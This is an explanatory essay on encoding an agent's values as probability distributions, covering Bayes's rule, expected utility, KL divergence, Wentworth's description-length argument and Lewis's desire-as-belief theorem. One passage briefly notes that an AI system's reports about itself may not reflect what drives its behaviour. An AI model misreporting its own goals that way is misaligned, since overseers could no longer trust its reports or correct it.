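# Can an Agent's Values Be Safely Represented as Probability Distributions?

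## Beliefs, values and four requirements for a safe encoding

In decision theory and AI research, an agent is anything whose behaviour people can usefully explain by what it believes and what it wants. Most theories represent beliefs as probabilities and wants as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the agent prefers whatever has the higher average number. Some theories use probabilities for both, so that a goal is "a prediction the agent works to make true", as the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) puts it in *Math for AI Safety*. Levine illustrates this with a creature that "expects" a body temperature of 37°C. Cold surprises the creature, so it puts on a coat, which makes the expectation true.

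A forecaster who expects sun and sees rain should change the forecast, but a creature that expects 37°C and measures 35°C keeps the expectation and changes its temperature. Its expectation is a goal distribution, a probability distribution that gives more probability to outcomes the agent wants more. (Papers also call it a target distribution, a preference distribution or prior preferences.) *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, a paper on fatigue and depression, treats the body's set points as the averages of prior beliefs about the states the body should be in. The spread of each distribution corresponds to the range compatible with life, which is very narrow for blood oxygen and wider for blood pressure.

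Can an agent's values be safely represented this way? Besides body temperature, the question applies to some planning algorithms and a common way of fine-tuning language models, which also represent what the agent should pursue as a probability distribution. Answering it takes a little probability theory and decision theory.

### Credence and evidence

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, a number from 0 to 1. Under the rules in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, an agent's credences in a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must hold, are never negative and sum to 1. The agent's credence in any proposition is the sum of its credences in the possibilities where that proposition is true.

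One argument for the rules is that breaking them can cost money. Suppose someone has credence 0.75 that a claim is true and 0.30 that it is false. Based on those credences, 75 dollars is a fair price for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the claim is true, and 30 dollars is a fair price for one that pays 100 dollars if it is false. If they buy both, they spend 105 dollars and collect 100, whether the claim is true or false. Some philosophers find this too practical a reason for a rule about belief, and argue instead that credences that break the rules are needlessly inaccurate.

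Bayes's rule governs how credences change. Say the creature is in a cave and has credence 0.2 that the weather outside is freezing and 0.8 that it is mild. A draught reaches the cave on nine freezing days in ten and on three mild days in ten. That makes four possibilities:

- freezing with a draught, 0.18
- freezing without one, 0.02
- mild with a draught, 0.24
- mild without one, 0.56

The creature feels a draught. It sets the probabilities of the two possibilities without a draught to zero and scales up the other two until they sum to 1. Its credence in freezing weather rises from 0.2 to 0.18/0.42, or about 0.43. In symbols, P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), where H is the hypothesis and E is the evidence.

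### Utility and the four axioms

The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the action will lead to it. Suppose the creature assigns a utility of 10 to a mild walk without a coat, 7 to any walk with a coat, and 0 to a freezing walk without a coat. Before the draught, going without the coat has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is higher than the 7 for taking it. After the draught, this falls to 0.57 × 10 = 5.7, so the creature takes the coat. The evidence changed the creature's credences and its choice, but not its utilities.

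The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains where such numbers could come from. Someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This order doesn't show how far apart the three options are, but the person's preferences over lotteries do. If they are indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok must therefore score 3/4 if Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff 1, or 4 if they score 1 and 5. Both scales describe the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. In general, multiplying every utility by a positive number a and adding any number b leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Probabilities can't be rescaled this way because they must sum to 1, so any formula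 that turns utilities into probabilities has to determine how the utilities' scale and starting point affect the result.

Why should an agent care about averages at all? In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
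- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A for the agent, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers B to A, it also prefers a chance of B to the same chance of A when both lotteries otherwise yield the same thing, C. This holds whatever C is.

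Independence matters most for what follows. Suppose the holidaymaker will go to Amsterdam if a coin lands tails, and must choose now between Cardiff and Bangkok in case it lands heads. If they prefer Cardiff to Bangkok, they should choose Cardiff, because tails leads to Amsterdam either way. The axiom therefore makes an outcome's contribution to a lottery depend only on its own utility and probability, not on the other possible outcomes. An agent that would rather toss a coin between two cities than go to either for certain breaks the axiom.

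People also violate the independence axiom, as in a famous case from the economist Maurice Allais. Someone chooses between two options and then draws one of 100 tickets. The safe option pays 2,400 dollars on every ticket. The gamble pays nothing on ticket 1, 2,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34, and 2,400 dollars on the rest. Many people take the safe option. But if tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the gamble. This change affects only tickets on which the two options pay the same amount, so switching violates independence. Decision theorists disagree about how to respond. Some weaken the axiom, while others redescribe the outcomes so that winning nothing after turning down a sure 2,400 dollars counts as worse than winning nothing otherwise.

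### Surprise, cross-entropy and KL divergence

If someone gave an outcome probability x, its surprise is log₂(1/x) bits. An outcome expected with certainty carries no surprise, one with probability 1/2 carries one bit, and one with probability 1/8 carries three. The three quantities below are defined using p, the distribution that outcomes really come from, and q, the distribution an observer expects.

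- Entropy, H(p) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)), is the average surprise of an observer who expects the true distribution.
- Cross-entropy, H(p, q) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/q(x)), is the average surprise of an observer who expects q while outcomes come from p.
- KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = H(p, q) − H(p), is the excess: how much more surprise the observer suffers, on average, for expecting q instead of p.

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It measures how far apart they are, but unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on their order. For example, an observer who expects a biased coin that lands heads nine times in ten, but watches a fair one, gets 0.15 bits of surprise from each head and 3.32 from each tail, or 1.74 on average. An observer who expects a fair coin gets exactly one bit from every toss, whether the coin is fair or biased.

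| Outcomes come from | Observer expects | Cross-entropy | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | Biased coin | 1.74 bits | 1.00 bit | 0.74 bits |
| Biased coin | Fair coin | 1.00 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The gap is far larger if a two-headed coin replaces the biased one. An observer who expects only heads would find a tail from the fair coin infinitely surprising, so the divergence in that order is infinite. In the other order, where the observer expects a fair coin and the coin has two heads, the divergence is one bit.

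A designer who wants an agent to bring outcomes close to a goal distribution must therefore choose which distribution comes first in the comparison. If the actual outcomes come first, the agent receives an infinite penalty for any chance of an outcome to which the goal gives probability zero. The penalty is instead infinite for leaving out anything the goal includes if the goal comes first. Active inference, the neuroscientific theory behind the coat example, uses the related cross-entropy as one part of expected free energy, its score for ranking plans.

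### Why beliefs and values usually stay apart

Levine summarizes the ordinary view as "Beliefs answer to what is true, goals to what is good". Philosophers speak of two directions of fit. An agent does well to adjust its beliefs to fit the world, but with desires, as *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* describes it, the agent does well when the world comes to fit them. A thermometer reading of 35°C gives the creature a reason to believe that it is cold, but no reason to want to be cold.

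The classic source is David Hume's eighteenth-century *Of the influencing motives of the will*. Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can only direct existing desires. He held that a desire does not represent anything, so no truth can contradict it, and people can call it unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or leads them to choose means that will not work. Neil Sinhababu's *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* gives a modern version, in which reasoning can change a desire only if its premises include a desire. Opponents of the view think that a belief about what is good can sometimes motivate a person by itself. David Lewis used a theorem to argue against one precise form of that idea.

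A distribution can serve as a goal without being a claim about the future, provided that the agent uses it as a goal. Whether desires can be predictions therefore matters less to a designer than it might seem to. The philosophers Arpaly and Schroeder object to theories that identify desire with a prediction of reward, roughly because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* replies that this objection rests on a misconception of what desires must be like.

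A more practical difficulty is that an agent needs its beliefs and its goals at the same time. The cold creature has to believe that it is at 35°C while aiming for 37°C, and a single expectation cannot represent both. *Active inference and speech motor control* discusses this objection for bodily movement and credits it to Yon and colleagues. If one prediction represents both where a body part is and where it should go, then holding the prediction firmly enough to drive the movement means discounting feedback about where the body part is. But people do monitor and correct their movements as they make them.

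The difficulty does not rule out every encoding of values as probabilities. In Levine's version, the agent has a world-model distribution, which it uses to predict the results of its actions, and a separate goal distribution. This keeps predictions separate from goals only as long as the agent handles the two distributions differently, because the probabilities themselves don't show which distribution is the forecast and which is the goal.

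### Four requirements

Call an encoding of values as a probability distribution safe if it meets four requirements.

1. The encoding preserves the intended preferences. An agent acting on the distribution should rank its options as the person who set the goal would, and the options include gambles. Putting the outcomes in the right order is not enough, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes clear. One gamble offers even odds of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another offers even odds of 0 and 5. The first wins, by 3 to 2.5. Raise the 5 to 10 and the four outcomes stay in the same order, but now the second gamble wins, by 5 to 3.

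2. Evidence does not shift values, and values do not distort beliefs. Suppose the creature's goal distribution gives probability 0.9 to 37°C and 0.1 to 34°C, and its temperature falls to 34°C. If it mistook the goal for a credence and applied Bayes's rule, it would drop 37°C to zero and raise 34°C to 1. It would then want to be cold. The opposite mistake is to disbelieve an accurate thermometer because the goal distribution makes 34°C improbable. Evidence may still change wants that depend on beliefs: a creature that wants a coat only for warmth can stop wanting it on learning that the day is mild.

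3. A slightly wrong goal does limited harm. People seldom manage to write down exactly what they want, and an encoding that copied their stated preferences perfectly would copy the errors as well. Levine gives the example of a content recommender that its makers intend to benefit users but score by the time users spend on the platform. Content that leaves people angry, misinformed or addicted can score well simply because it holds their attention. The requirement is that the loss, judged by what people really wanted, stays in proportion to the error in the goal. It does not cover errors of belief. Levine's pizza-delivery drone has a harmless goal and a map that mislabels a highway as the delivery address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. No way of writing the goal would fix the map.

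4. People can read and correct the goal. Levine calls an AI system legible to the extent that researchers can understand how it represents concepts internally, and steerable to the extent that simple interventions change its behaviour in predictable ways. Applied to goals, the first is easy for a distribution over a handful of temperatures, which fits in a small table. It is much harder for a language model's distribution over whole texts, which nobody can take in by inspection. Asking the system is an uncertain substitute, since what it reports may not be what drives its behaviour; *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes testable conditions for telling whether an agent's reported beliefs really account for its actions. Correction has troubles of its own. The current technique for steering language models while they run, activation steering, is in Levine's judgement often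 brittle and unreliable.

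## Rewriting a utility function as a probability distribution

The standard formula for turning utilities into probabilities is

g(x) = exp(u(x)/T) / Z

where u(x) is the utility of outcome x, and T, the temperature, is a positive number that the designer picks. Z is the sum of exp(u(x)/T) over all the outcomes, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose an agent can bring about three outcomes, with utilities 0, 1 and 2. At T = 1 the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. They sum to 11.11, so the goal distribution g gives the outcomes probabilities of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. At T = 0.5 the probabilities are about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87.

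Adding 10 to all three utilities does not change g, because it multiplies Z and every exponential by the same factor. If we instead divided each utility by their total, the addition would change the probabilities from 0, 1/3 and 2/3 to nearly equal values, even though the preferences are the same.

### Why minimising cross-entropy maximises expected utility

The exponential works because surprise is a logarithm, and the two cancel. Natural logarithms measure surprise in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. In these units, an observer who expects g and sees x gets a surprise of

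ln(1/g(x)) = ln Z − u(x)/T

If an action leads to outcomes with distribution p, averaging both sides over p gives

H(p, g) = ln Z − (expected utility)/T

The agent's actions cannot change Z or T, so one action has a lower cross-entropy than another exactly when it has a higher expected utility.

At T = 1, the three outcomes have surprises of 2.41, 1.41 and 0.41 nats. A coin toss between the worst and best outcomes has an average surprise of 1.41 nats and an expected utility of 1, both the same as the middle outcome's. So the conversion preserves preferences between gambles as well as the order of the outcomes.

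*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) gives the same derivation for a finite set of trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions. Levine states the general conclusion: "Nothing is lost by writing preferences as a distribution". This holds in the case Levine has in mind, a bounded utility on a finite set of observations. It can fail when there are infinitely many outcomes, or when the agent has preferences about how its observations fit together over time.

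### Making the world cheap to describe

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) gives the equivalence a more concrete meaning. An efficient code uses short strings for common things and long strings for rare ones. Morse code, for example, uses a single dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". The best code for a distribution g describes each outcome in as many bits as its surprise under g, so cross-entropy is the average length of a description in that code.

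Wentworth applies this to building a house, using a model of the world that gives high probability to a house on the site. In a code built for this model, a finished house has a shorter description than a pile of lumber, so turning the lumber into a house shortens the description of the world. The model is deliberately wrong about the world at the start because it serves as a utility function. Every utility function on a finite set of outcomes has a family of such models, one for each temperature.

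Wentworth guessed that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had probably already said all this. A commenter confirmed it, pointing to the cross-entropy in expected free energy.

### The entropy term

By the definition of KL divergence, cross-entropy splits into two terms:

H(p, g) = H(p) + KL(p‖g)

An agent could minimise the whole sum or only the divergence, and the results differ. The table shows three things the agent might bring about in the example at T = 1. The last three columns are in nats.

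| What the agent brings about | Expected utility | Cross-entropy | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The third outcome for certain | 2.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Outcomes in the proportions of g | 1.58 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Even odds of all three | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.10 | 0.31 |

An agent that minimises cross-entropy always picks the third outcome, which is the best. One that minimises KL divergence matches its distribution over outcomes to g, so it gets the worst outcome about one time in eleven. If it had to choose between the best outcome for certain and even odds of all three, it would take the even odds, because their KL divergence from g is 0.31, compared with 0.41 for the certain outcome. An agent that maximised expected utility with the same utilities would choose the best outcome for certain.

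Multiplying the divergence by T and rearranging shows that the second agent maximises expected utility plus T times the entropy of the outcomes, so it values unpredictability for its own sake. Ortega and Braun (2011) prove in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* that g is the distribution that maximises this sum. They interpret the extra term as accounting for the resources that decision-making uses. An agent with limited resources uses some of them for every step away from its default behaviour, and when the default is to treat all options alike, the deduction for those resources takes the form of an entropy bonus.

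The same term separates the two objectives in plans with many steps. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk et al., 2026) starts from a KL-type objective and adds a penalty for the agent's uncertainty about its own actions. The result is cross-entropy planning, which the paper shows is equivalent to maximising expected reward.

### Holding entropy fixed

Wentworth wants to claim that agents make the world resemble a particular model, which is stronger than claiming that they make it shorter to describe. The stronger claim requires removing the entropy term from the cross-entropy. If every option leads to the same entropy, the term is a constant, and minimising cross-entropy is the same as minimising KL divergence. Wentworth offers thermodynamics as a case where an agent cannot reduce entropy. But such an agent may still be able to increase entropy, in which case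 the two objectives are still not equivalent.

Wentworth handles all other cases by redescribing the world. Suppose an agent can determine an outcome by flipping a coin or rolling a die. In the new description, the coin flip and die roll both always happen, and the agent chooses only which one determines the outcome. The description includes both results, so its entropy is the same whichever the agent chooses. The goal distribution treats the added results as uniformly random, which adds the same constant to every option's cross-entropy.

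The construction changes the KL agent's choice in the three-outcome example. Suppose a three-sided die produces the even odds, and the description includes its roll even when the agent ignores it. Both options then have an entropy of 1.10 nats. The divergence of the certain third outcome stays at 0.41, while that of the even odds rises from 0.31 to 1.41. The agent therefore chooses the certain third outcome, as a maximiser of expected utility would.

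So the mathematics is right, but the interpretation is weaker. The agent now makes the enlarged world as close as it can to the enlarged model, and its best option still leaves a gap of 0.41 nats. It never produces the outcomes in the proportions 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. An anonymous commenter on the post argued similarly that an agent with complete control over the world would drive the entropy to zero and settle on the single best state. Wentworth agreed, adding that the divergence determines which state that is. The phrase "makes the world look like a model" may suggest varied outcomes, so it matters whether the entropy term is still in the objective.

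### Temperature and the meaning of the probabilities

Utility theory does not determine the temperature T. Doubling every utility does not change an agent's preferences, but it has the same effect on g as halving T. Two designers with identical preferences can therefore write down different goal distributions, one giving the best outcome a probability of 0.67 and the other 0.87, without either making a mistake. As T approaches zero, the probability of the best outcome approaches 1, and as T grows without limit, g approaches equal probability for every outcome.

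Temperature changes the decisions of an agent that minimises KL divergence, but only sets the units for one that minimises cross-entropy. At T = 0.5, the certain third outcome has a divergence of 0.14 nats and the even odds have 1.04, so the agent that preferred the even odds at T = 1 now prefers the certain outcome. Temperature also matters whenever the objective contains another term with its own units. For example, expected free energy subtracts the information an agent expects to gain, and halving T doubles the weight of the goal relative to that information.

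The number of outcomes also affects the probabilities. Suppose there are 100 different outcomes with utility 0 and one with utility 2. At T = 1, the good outcome gets a probability of only 0.07, and the others share 0.93. An agent minimising cross-entropy still aims for the good outcome, because it compares outcomes one at a time and 0.07 is the largest single probability. Someone who read the distribution as a forecast, or as a summary of the agent's goals, would wrongly conclude that the agent wants a mediocre outcome.

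The same issue limits an argument in the opposite direction, from probabilities to values. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, start with a system's probabilities and look for a reward for each event. They require rewards to be real numbers and to add up, so that the reward of coffee and a croissant is the reward of coffee plus the reward of a croissant given coffee. They also require more probable events to have higher rewards. They prove that only the logarithm of the probability, times a positive constant, meets all these conditions.

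The result explains why logarithms keep appearing, but a designer need not accept that more probable events are always more desirable. In the three-outcome example at T = 1, "the first or the second outcome" has probability 0.33 and the second outcome alone has probability 0.24, so the first of these events has the higher reward. Yet an agent with these utilities would prefer getting the second outcome for certain to getting one of the two without knowing which. The logarithm of g works as a utility for fully specified outcomes, but it can be misleading for events that include more than one outcome.

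### Utilities without an upper limit

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Daniel Kokotajlo raised a problem with goals such as making as many paperclips as possible. However many paperclips a world contains, another world could contain more, so an agent with this goal has no best state to aim for. But no description can be shorter than zero bits, so an agent that shortens descriptions does seem to have one. It is therefore unclear how the two agents can be equivalent.

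Rohin Shah replied that a world with room for more paperclips also takes more bits to describe before it is optimised, so there are more bits to save. Wentworth's technical answer was that the problem does not arise with finitely many outcomes and finite utilities. With infinitely many outcomes, the exponentials may sum to infinity, and then dividing by Z does not give a probability distribution. This happens even if every possible number of paperclips has a utility of 1, so unbounded utilities are not the only cause.

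Wentworth's solution is to cap the number of paperclips, give each one a utility of 1, and then raise the cap. As the cap rises, the description of every world gets longer without limit. But at T = 1, the description of a world with seven paperclips is always two nats shorter than that of a world with five. An agent can compare worlds by these differences and ignore the infinite part that all the descriptions share. Statisticians do something similar with improper distributions, whose weights have an infinite sum.

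An improper distribution still allows comparisons between particular outcomes, but it can't serve as a goal distribution. It gives no outcome a probability, so nobody can draw samples from it, and an agent has no proportions to match. Ortega and Braun state their 2009 conversion for any countable set of outcomes with utilities bounded above. A constant utility over infinitely many outcomes meets those conditions, but the exponentials of its utilities have an infinite sum, so the theorem must also require that this sum be finite.

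### Outcomes with probability zero

The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so a distribution derived from finite utilities contains no zeros. A designer who writes the distribution directly can easily include some. For example, the goal of the creature with probability 0.9 on 37°C and 0.1 on 34°C gives zero to every other temperature, so the surprise of 36°C is infinite. If the creature minimises cross-entropy, it will accept 34°C for certain to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of 36°C, which the designer surely did not intend.

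Zeros also violate the continuity axiom. The creature ranks 34°C between 37°C and 36°C, so the axiom requires some lottery over 37°C and 36°C to be exactly as good as 34°C. No such lottery exists, because any chance of 36°C makes a lottery infinitely bad. If every available plan carries some chance of 36°C, all the plans are infinitely bad and the creature has no basis for choosing between them.

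Very small probabilities cause a milder version of the same problem. The gap between 0.9 and 0.1 corresponds to a utility difference of 2.2 nats, while the gap between one in a million and one in a billion corresponds to 6.9. Someone checking a table of probabilities would probably focus on the large entries, even though the largest differences in utility can be among the tiny ones. Rounding one in a million down to zero barely changes the distribution, but it changes the utility by an infinite amount. To limit the harm from small errors, a designer therefore needs to set a lower limit on the probabilities, or choose the utilities first and convert them to probabilities afterwards.

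### Preferences about whole histories

Agents usually act over many steps, and many formulations use one goal distribution g per step. Levine converts this kind of goal into a utility by summing ln g(x) over the observations. The resulting utility cannot represent some ordinary preferences.

Suppose someone would rather have coffee one day and tea the other, in either order, than the same drink twice. Even a separate probability distribution for each day cannot represent this preference. Because they prefer coffee then tea to coffee twice, the second day's distribution would have to make tea more likely than coffee. But they also prefer tea then coffee to tea twice, which would require the same distribution to make coffee more likely than tea.

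The limit comes from scoring each step separately, and ordinary rewards have it too. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) found tasks and orderings of trajectories that cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a richer description of the state resolves one of the counterexamples. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared several alternatives and found five that can each express orderings of behaviour that the other four cannot, so there may be no replacement that suits every purpose.

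More recently, Rosas and colleagues treat adding memory to the state as a general remedy. In the drinks example, including yesterday's drink in today's observation and giving higher probability to a change is enough. A designer can also define the goal distribution over whole histories. Ortega and Braun do this by making each step's probability depend on everything before it, and they note that a second coffee then need not be worth as much as the first. But the number of histories grows quickly. Thirty days of coffee or tea make more than a billion, far too many for a person to read and correct one by one.

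### What the rewriting does to safety

When the conversion works and the agent minimises cross-entropy, the rewriting alone makes the agent neither safer nor more dangerous, because every option keeps its place in the ranking. For example, the designers of the content recommender could replace its score, the time users spend on the platform, with a goal distribution that gives high probability to long sessions. The recommender would still show the same misinformation to the same people. To change its behaviour, the designers would have to change what it values or use an objective that treats the distribution differently.

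## Lewis's theorem against treating desire as belief

The exponential formula leaves an agent with two distributions, a world-model for predicting and a goal distribution for wanting. One distribution could be enough if the agent had credences about what is good, just as it has credences about the weather, and wanted each thing exactly as much as it believed that thing to be good. This is the desire-as-belief thesis. In 1988 the philosopher David Lewis proved that, except in trivial cases, no agent can satisfy it under the standard rules for valuing and learning.

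Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted in 1999) opens with a philosophy department that must hire either Neiss or Meane. Neiss is affable, fair-minded and an old friend of one of the voters. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. The voter would much rather have Neiss as a colleague, yet votes for Meane, believing that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. Opponents of Hume see this as a belief moving someone against their desires. Lewis, who sided with Hume, replied that the wish to hire the best candidate is also a desire, though a cold one, without enthusiasm. An opponent could accept this but add that the cold desire is just the belief. Lewis tries to rule this out with the theorem.

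### The thesis and its assumptions

Let A be a proposition, such as "the department hires Meane", and let A° (read "A halo") be the proposition that A would be good. P is the agent's credence, and V(A) is the value of A, meaning how strongly the agent desires it. The thesis is the equation

V(A) = P(A°)

In the simplest version, goodness is all or nothing, and values run from 0 to 1 to match credences. The equation must hold for every rational agent, before and after the agent learns something. A° must also be the same proposition for every agent and at all times, as Hájek and Pettit (2004) stress in *Desire Beyond Belief*.

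Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) observe in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* that the proof is the same if A° means that A would satisfy the agent's own considered desires, so A° need not stand for anything objective. They also follow the philosopher Ruth Weintraub in reading the thesis as a claim about rational agents. No theorem is needed to refute it as a claim about ordinary people, since they often fail to want what they think is good.

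The value of a proposition comes from Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory:

V(A) = Σ P(w | A) × u(w)

Here w is a complete way the world could be, and u(w) is its utility. V(A) is therefore how good the agent would expect things to be after learning A. Russell and Hawthorne (2015), in *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, illustrate this with two boxes. Box A contains 100 dollars if a coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails, while Box B contains 80 dollars. Someone who doesn't know how the coin landed should value getting Box A at 50 dollars and Box B at 80, so getting Box B is better news for them even if the coin did land heads.

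Worlds in which A is false do not count towards V(A), the value of A, because their probability given A is zero. Learning that A is true rules out only those worlds, so it leaves V(A) unchanged as long as the utilities stay fixed. This is the premise called Invariance.

### The proof

Lewis's original proof used a rule for updating credences that is more general than Bayes's rule and allows for evidence that leaves the agent uncertain. *Desire as belief II* (1996, reprinted in 1999) replaced that proof with a shorter one that needs only Bayes's rule.

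1. By the thesis, the value of A is P(A°).
2. Suppose the agent learns A. Its credence in A° becomes P(A° | A), and since the thesis still holds, this is also the new value of A.
3. By Invariance, the new value equals the old one.
4. So P(A° | A) = P(A°), which means that A and A° are independent. Learning that A is true tells the agent nothing about whether A is good.
5. The first four steps apply to every rational state of mind, so A and A° must remain independent whatever the agent learns. But some evidence makes them dependent.

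For example, learning that at least one of A and A° is true raises the credence in A°, because it rules out the possibility that both are false. It does not change the credence in A° given A, because A is false in that possibility.

Suppose the voter is waiting for the result. The voter has credence 0.5 that the department has hired Meane and 0.6 that hiring Meane would be good, and treats the two as independent. A trustworthy colleague then says that either the department has hired Meane or hiring Meane would be good.

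| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Department hires Meane, which is good | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Department hires Meane, which is not good | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Department hires Neiss, and Meane would have been good | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Department hires Neiss, and Meane would not have been good | 0.20 | 0 |

The voter's credence that hiring Meane would be good rises from 0.6 to 0.75, but the same credence conditional on the department having hired Meane is still 0.6 (0.375/0.625). According to the thesis, the voter should now desire the hiring of Meane to degree 0.75. According to Jeffrey's formula, the degree is still 0.6, since the colleague ruled out only a possibility in which Meane did not get the job. If the voter then learned that Meane had got it, the desire would, on the thesis, have to drop from 0.75 to 0.6 only because it had come true.

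Hájek and Pettit point out that weakening the equation to "roughly equal" or "proportional" does not help, because the credence in A° and the credence in A° given A can differ greatly, and either can be the larger. If the voter starts with independent credences of 0.01 in both A and A°, the colleague's remark raises the credence in A° to about 0.50 and leaves the credence in A° given A at 0.01. If the evidence is instead that A is true or A° is false, the first voter's credence in A° falls to 0.43, while the credence in A° given A stays at 0.6.

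The thesis holds only for agents that are already certain about the relevant matters. Russell and Hawthorne derive what they call the Pessimistic Conclusion, that "whatever is not good, must be the case". For example, a voter who suspects that hiring Meane would be bad would have to be sure that, if it is bad, the department will do it. Their proof relies on the fact that the order in which an agent learns two things does not affect its final beliefs, and on Jeffrey's definition of value. Invariance follows from that definition, so the proof does not list it as a premise.

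### Does learning something change its value?

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance. On the usual interpretation of Jeffrey's theory, V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be. Once the agent has learned A, it is no longer news, so V(A) must move to the neutral point, the value of a tautology such as "1 = 1". Bradley and Stefánsson point out that someone who is nearly certain of surviving the day will not be excited to hear that they will. People also stop being willing to pay for a thing once they know they have it.

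The disagreement is partly about where to put zero on the scale of value. Suppose someone has an even chance of receiving 100 dollars. If value is measured in dollars received, receiving the money is worth 100 both before and after a letter confirms the payment, so Invariance holds. If value is measured relative to what the person expects, receiving the money is worth 50 before the letter and 0 afterwards, while not receiving it goes from −50 to −100. The gap between the two outcomes is always 100, so both scales lead to the same choices, and the letter only moves the zero point on the second scale. *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (2014), which also argues against Invariance, notes that Jeffrey accepted a thesis that implies it.

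Rejecting Invariance does not rescue the simple thesis if A° keeps its meaning. On the news scale, everything the agent is certain of has the same constant value k as a tautology. Suppose the voter learns that the department has hired Meane and that this is good. The thesis gives the hiring a value of 1, so k must be 1. But if the voter had instead learned that the hiring is not good, k would have to be 0. Since k is constant, it cannot be both, so the thesis fails on the news scale too.

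Lewis had a separate reason for expecting opponents of Hume to accept Invariance. A complete description of a world would include what is good in that world, so an agent could determine the world's value from the description without consulting its own beliefs. For instance, a world where pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer endlessly would count as good, however unlikely the agent thinks it is. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such a description would have to include a claim about its own goodness, and that someone can believe it would be good if it rained tomorrow without accepting such self-referential claims. The reply weakens Lewis's argument for Invariance, but a designer can stipulate fixed utilities, and Invariance then follows from Jeffrey's formula.

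### Keeping facts and values independent

The colleague's remark mixes a fact about the hiring with a judgement about what is good. In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) show that the thesis and Invariance are compatible if factual and evaluative propositions are kept separate. They divide each possible world into a factual part, which contains all the facts, and an evaluative part, which contains everything about what is good. The probability of a world is the probability of its factual part multiplied by that of its evaluative part. Learning facts therefore never changes the agent's credences about values, so a factual A stays independent of a purely evaluative A°.

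They agree with Lewis that three claims are jointly inconsistent:

- The desire for A is always the belief that A is desirable.
- The desire for A never changes on learning that A is true.
- A and the proposition that A is desirable are sometimes correlated.

Humeans drop the first claim. Bradley and List drop the third in their construction, and they argue that someone who accepts correlations has no good reason to keep the second.

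The construction avoids the contradiction, but it rules out a lot of ordinary reasoning. Suppose the voter assigns probability 0.5 to Neiss being a plagiarist, independently of whether the department will hire Meane. Hiring Meane is good with probability 0.9 if Neiss is a plagiarist and 0.3 otherwise, or 0.6 overall. The voter then learns that the committee has investigated and will hire Meane if Neiss is a plagiarist and Neiss if not. The voter's credence that hiring Meane would be good stays at 0.6, but conditional on the department hiring Meane, it is now 0.9. Ordinary factual evidence has therefore destroyed the independence that the proof requires.

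Bradley and List would say that the value of hiring Meane may well change once the voter learns of the hiring, because the hiring reveals something about Neiss. But Jeffrey's formula already accounts for this by averaging over the worlds in which the hiring happens, so it gives the hiring a value of 0.9 before the voter hears the result. A voter who follows the thesis and one who follows Jeffrey's formula therefore disagree even before the result is out.

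Bradley and List themselves find the thesis least objectionable when A is a complete description of the facts. Whether hiring Meane would be good depends on facts about Neiss, but whether a fully described outcome would be good does not depend on any further facts. Even then, an agent with credences of this kind could never learn what is good from what people say, choose or regret, because these are all facts. Factual evidence could neither distort its values nor correct them.

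Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, suggests a less drastic restriction, on which an agent that learns by Bayes's rule may be unable to learn some propositions. Perhaps nobody can learn only that A is true and keep all their judgements about what is good unchanged. If beliefs about the good must motivate, rationality might forbid updates that break the connection between those beliefs and motivation. Williams finds this the natural place to resist the proof, but the reply still needs a positive account of how an agent should respond to a plain fact. An algorithm that applies Bayes's rule to whatever data it receives has no such restriction.

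### How likely to be good, and how good

The simple thesis also has a problem unrelated to learning. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, who fall overboard and are about to drown. They would be almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally certain about Bob. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one, by which they mean that they would be indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither. By the thesis, their credence that saving both would be good should then be about twice a number close to 1, but a credence cannot exceed 1.

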